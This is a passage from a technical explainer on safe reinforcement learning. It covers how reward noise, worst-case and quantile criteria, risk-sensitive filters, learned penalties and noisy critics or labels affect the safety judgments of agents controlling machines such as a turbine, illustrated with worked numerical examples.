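More data does not correct this error. The average of 100 readings of one transition is close to the true reward, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. But Hans and colleagues fit their safety function to min-reward samples by least squares, which estimates the average min-reward. With thousands of 100-step runs, the fit would converge to −1.5 instead of the true minimum reward. Keeping the lowest reading from all runs would be worse, since the lowest of the 1,000 readings in ten runs averages −2.2.

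Noise also lowers the min-reward of longer recordings, because each extra step is another chance of a low reading. But an agent has to record for long enough to catch delayed damage. The quiet turbine's min-reward averages −0.5 over 10 steps, which passes, but the turbine fails over 100 steps.

Most of these errors are on the cautious side. After "increase" at a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, three true rewards fall below −1. The run looks harmless only if noise lifts all three above that threshold and leaves the other rewards above it, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

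A separate cost signal that registers only actual damage avoids the problem because reward noise doesn't affect it. Its total stays at 0 over 100 steps without damage. The signal must come from a separate measurement, such as an inspection of the turbine. If engineers instead label damage by comparing the noisy reward with $\tau$, the labels contain the same errors. A damage detector can also raise false alarms, and at a rate of 0.1% per step they affect 9.5% of 100-step runs.

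### Ways to remove the noise

If only the reward is available, the simplest remedy is to estimate the mean reward of each transition and take the minimum of those means. Averaging four readings per transition halves the standard deviation, which puts the quiet turbine four standard deviations above $\tau$ and cuts the chance of a false alarm over 100 steps from 90% to 0.3%. Where states rarely repeat, fitting a smooth function to the rewards can average out the noise instead.

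This remedy can hide real harm if the averages mix different outcomes. Suppose an action earns 1 point 99% of the time and wrecks the turbine the other 1% of the time, which earns −50. Its mean reward is 0.49, so the action passes. The agent should instead average the readings separately for each next state and then take the lowest average. This works only if the state shows whether the turbine has broken.

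Another option is to judge each step by a low quantile of its reward. The 5% quantile is the value that the reward falls below 5% of the time. Averaging only the rewards below this value gives the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which also takes the severity of bad outcomes into account. These are the results for the quiet turbine:

| Rule | Value | Verdict at $\tau = -1$ | What it gives up |
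|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 100 recorded rewards | −1.5 on average | usually fails | most harmless actions |
| Lowest mean reward | 1 | passes | rare harm, if a mean mixes different outcomes |
| 5% quantile of each reward | −0.64 | passes | harm with a probability below 5% per step |
| 5% CVaR of each reward | −1.06 | fails | rare harm, if milder outcomes outweigh it |

The quantile has to apply to each step rather than to the minimum over a run. Every long run contains some low readings, so even the median of the minimum over 100 steps is −1.46.

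A quantile rule is equivalent to a limit on failure probability. For normal noise, the 5% quantile is at or above $\tau$ exactly when the probability of a reward below $\tau$ is at most 5%. Suppose the designer instead limits the failure probability over a whole run, but still defines failure by the recorded reward. The quiet turbine then has a "failure risk" of 90%, and reducing it to 1% would require lowering the threshold to −2.72. The worst true reward after "increase" is −1.32, and a reading of it would fall below the new threshold only 8% of the time. A tolerated failure probability therefore works much better when a separate cost signal defines failure.

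Estimating extreme quantiles also takes a lot of data. With 100 runs, an estimate of the worst 1% depends on about one run. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a standard curve for extreme values to the high-cost runs, and reuses runs from earlier policies to get more of them. The method reduced violations during training while keeping returns competitive.

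*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids modelling the tail by using an inequality that needs only the mean and variance. The probability of falling at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean is at most $1/(1 + k^2)$. For the quiet turbine, this bound is 20%, while the true probability is 2.3%. The bound holds for any distribution, but a filter that uses it will reject many harmless actions.

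### Heger's worst-case criterion

When transitions are random, some low rewards reflect real harm, and a designer has to decide how much weight to give them. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gives all the weight to the worst case. The best policy is the one with the highest worst possible return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in \Omega^\pi} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t(w),$$

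where $\Omega^\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$. The probability of each run plays no part.

Unlike the min-reward, this criterion adds up the rewards of the worst run. Without a discount, a reward of −10 followed by 100 rewards of 1 gives a return of 90, which is higher than the return of a harmless run that earns 50.

Heger's learning algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning, updates its estimates as follows:

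$$\hat Q(s, a) \leftarrow \min\left[\hat Q(s, a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a')\right].$$

The estimates start high and can only fall. If an action leads to disaster once, its estimate stays low even after a million successes. The algorithm therefore handles rare harm well once it has seen it, but gives no protection before the first disaster. It is also unsuitable for unbounded reward noise, which would keep lowering the estimates for as long as learning continued.

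García and Fernández call the worst-case criterion too restrictive because it accounts for severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. They attribute this objection to Mihatsch and Neuneier, whose *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* also describes worst-case optimality as typically too restrictive. García and Fernández also report that $\hat Q$-learning was so pessimistic in a test by Gaskett that it could do more harm than good. In that test, an agent had to walk near a cliff where chance affected its movements.

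Gaskett proposed a compromise that values the next state by a mixture of its best and worst actions:

$$r + \gamma\left[(1 - \beta) \max_{a'} Q(s', a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s', a')\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent was about as pessimistic as under $\hat Q$-learning but sometimes reached the goal. The rule's weakness is that it takes the minimum over the agent's own actions instead of over chance outcomes. If the next state offers one action worth 10 and another worth −90, the mixture is −40, although a competent agent would never choose the bad action.

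Heger's own relaxation, the *α-value*, is a quantile of the return. It ignores returns so low that they occur with a probability below $\alpha$, so an extremely rare disaster no longer determines the choice.

### A one-in-a-million outcome

Suppose a fast start of the turbine earns 10 points but has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, for a reward of −1,000. A slow start earns nothing and is harmless. The worst-case criterion rules out the fast start, even though it is better by 9.999 points on average and its failure risk is below any reasonable limit.

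This seems excessive for a single start, since most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk to a machine for a real gain. At one fast start a week, the risk is about 0.005% a year, but it would reach the 16% a year calculated earlier if a controller took it every three minutes. A designer who judges each action separately can miss this accumulation, whereas a worst-case rule forbids the action however often the agent would repeat it.

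The stronger argument for the worst case is that engineers rarely know such a small probability. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one trial every three minutes, this would take 17 years. A worst-case test needs only a list of possible outcomes, so engineers can still use it when the probabilities are guesses. If a mistake is irreversible, the agent also has no chance to correct a bad guess.

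A worst-case criterion is useful only if some alternative avoids the disaster. If the slow start could also destroy the turbine, with a probability of one in a billion, both actions would have a similar worst case, and the criterion would not reflect a thousandfold difference in risk. Irreversible harm justifies a worst-case rule when disturbances have known limits and a harmless alternative exists; otherwise, the designer has to compare probabilities.

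### Why averaging the recursion fails

Standard learning algorithms average over next states, so a researcher who applies them to a min-reward without changes gets a mixture of the two approaches. Suppose an action has a reward of 0, and the worst reward afterwards is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The worst reward of the whole run is then 0 or −10, which averages −5. But if the algorithm averages the next states' values before taking the minimum, it gets

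$$\min\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-10)\right) = 0.$$

With $\tau = -1$, an action with a 50% chance of serious damage passes. *To the Max* (2024) describes the same error for agents that maximise the highest reward of a run, and shows that the error can produce the wrong policy even in a simple random environment. It solves this by carrying an extra variable from step to step, which for a min-reward would be the lowest reward so far.

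Even when calculated correctly, the average worst reward is a poor safety measure. If the worst reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4 despite a 10% chance of damage. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) make this objection to values that average the worst violation in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which makes the average equal to the undiscounted failure risk.

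### Between the average and the worst case

Some measures let the designer choose how much weight to give to bad outcomes. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a filter on the following one:

$$\mathbb{R}_\beta[C] = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta C}\right].$$

Here $C$ is an uncertain cost and $\beta > 0$ sets the aversion to risk. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the measure approaches the average cost, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it approaches the worst case. Suppose an action costs 100 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing:

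| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.0001 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.22 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 31 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 86 |
| Worst case | 100 |

The measure rises very steeply as $\beta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, so a small change in $\beta$ can change whether an action that risks a rare disaster counts as safe. However, the measure stays finite for normally distributed costs, whose worst case is infinite. If such a cost has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the measure is $m + \beta v/2$.

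Lederer and colleagues first train a backup policy to minimise expected discounted cost. Let $V(s')$ be its expected cost from the next state. The filter makes the smallest change to the task policy's action for which

$$\mathbb{R}_\beta[V(s')] \le \xi.$$

Let $\bar\xi$ be a higher level, chosen so that every state with a value up to $\bar\xi$ satisfies the constraints. Whenever $V(s')$ exceeds $\bar\xi$, the quantity $e^{\beta(V(s') - \bar\xi)}$ is greater than 1, so its average is an upper bound on the probability of exceeding $\bar\xi$. The filter's condition limits this average to

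$$\delta = e^{-\beta(\bar\xi - \xi)}.$$

If the condition can be met at every step, the system stays safe for $K$ steps with a probability of at least $(1 - \delta)^K$. With a gap of 5 between the two levels and $\beta = 1$, $\delta$ is 0.7%, so the guaranteed chance of 100 safe steps is only 51%. With $\beta = 2$, it is 99.5%. But a higher $\beta$ also makes the condition harder to meet, and above a critical value no action meets it. Control theorists call this *neurotic breakdown*, and it is the same failure as a worst-case test that rejects every action.

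The filter's guarantee requires a known probability distribution over the possible dynamics. The experiment used a simulated half-cheetah with uncertain body mass, which had to stay below a speed of 2 while its task policy pushed it to run as fast as possible. A higher $\beta$ led to fewer violations and less reward, as the theory predicts. At the most permissive settings, there were about as many violations as without the filter, but they were smaller. Each setting had only three repetitions of 100 steps. The implementation also penalised violations of the safety condition instead of ruling them out, so the results show the trade-off between safety and reward but do not test the probability bound.

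Direct comparisons of risk criteria are scarce. Han and Zhu (2026) come close to one in *RCSP*, where a robot must pass through a gap before moving obstacles close it. The robot simulates several possible futures for each command and penalises the CVaR of the danger. It had no collisions in 60 simulated runs, while a version that penalised the average danger had one. That difference is too small to show which criterion is better. The final safety check had a much larger effect, since the robot collided in 47% of runs without it. The main comparison also doesn't include a version that uses only the worst simulated future.

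### ROSARL's learned penalty

A designer who prefers a penalty to a filter needs to know how randomness affects its size. *ROSARL* considers tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, and proposes the *Minmax penalty*

$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left[R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max}) \frac{D}{C}\right].$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time to end the task under any policy that is sure to end it. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as the ending depends more on chance. With rewards from −0.1 to 1 and a diameter of 20, the penalty is −22 when $C = 1$ and −44 when $C = 0.5$.

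According to the theorem, with any harsher penalty the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, and with any milder penalty the best policy is unsafe. The second claim is too strong. If one action reaches the goal for 1 point and the only other action falls into lava for 0 points, the best policy avoids the lava even with no penalty.

Calculating $C$ and $D$ would require comparing all policies, so the agent instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, which leaves out $C$. In a random environment, repeated failures lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty.

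One test used a grid world with lava, where the agent could slip, meaning that a random action replaced the one it chose. The probability of a slip was 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The agent learned larger penalties as slips became more likely, and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose, because it started next to the lava and no penalty can prevent a slip. In a simulated robot task with one large hazard, slips had little effect on failures or returns. In a harder task with several hazards, the method failed much less often than three standard algorithms but earned lower returns.

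These tests all add randomness to the transitions but not to the rewards. Reward noise would probably inflate the penalty, because the algorithm keeps the lowest and highest rewards it has recorded. If the true reward were 0 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, a million readings would range from about −4.9 to 4.9, so the penalty would reach at least 9.7 from noise alone. An inflated penalty favors safety, but *ROSARL* finds that larger penalties slow learning.

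### Errors in critics and labels

A safety critic can make random errors even if the rewards and costs are exact. Suppose three actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the three estimates averages 8.3, so an algorithm that chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost underestimates the danger. Noise has the opposite effect on the minimum reward over time, making its estimate too pessimistic.

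Gao, Ding and colleagues found this error in practice in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). By comparing critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes, they showed that two established algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training. Their remedy stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost in similar states. This reduced violations significantly without much loss of reward.

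Labels can also be wrong. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) trains driving policies on recordings that a supervisor stopped at the first unsafe step. The method trains a network to predict, from each part of a run, whether the run will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the increase in the prediction at that step. If the predictions before a stop are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The last cost includes a correction of 0.1 that brings the total to 1.

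They then corrupted the labels by moving the stops up to 15 steps earlier or later, and by flipping the safety labels of 20% of the runs. Violations rose less with their method than with a critic trained on the original stop labels or with a classifier of unsafe steps. Spreading the cost over many steps makes its exact position less important. But the method cannot repair a flipped label, because its correction makes the costs add up to the recorded label even when that label is wrong. The test used three training runs per method.

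People's judgments about which of two runs is safer are another source of noisy labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns costs from such comparisons and measures the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. In a navigation task, flipping 5% of the comparisons increased this distance from 16.8 to 24.5 for the paper's method and from 42.7 to 53.4 for a standard one.

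*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) limits the damage by keeping some safety labels out of training. The method derives safety scores from comparisons between runs, then uses the held-out labels to decide whether to certify the result. Flipped comparisons made the scores worse but never invalidated a certificate. The held-out labels still have to be correct.
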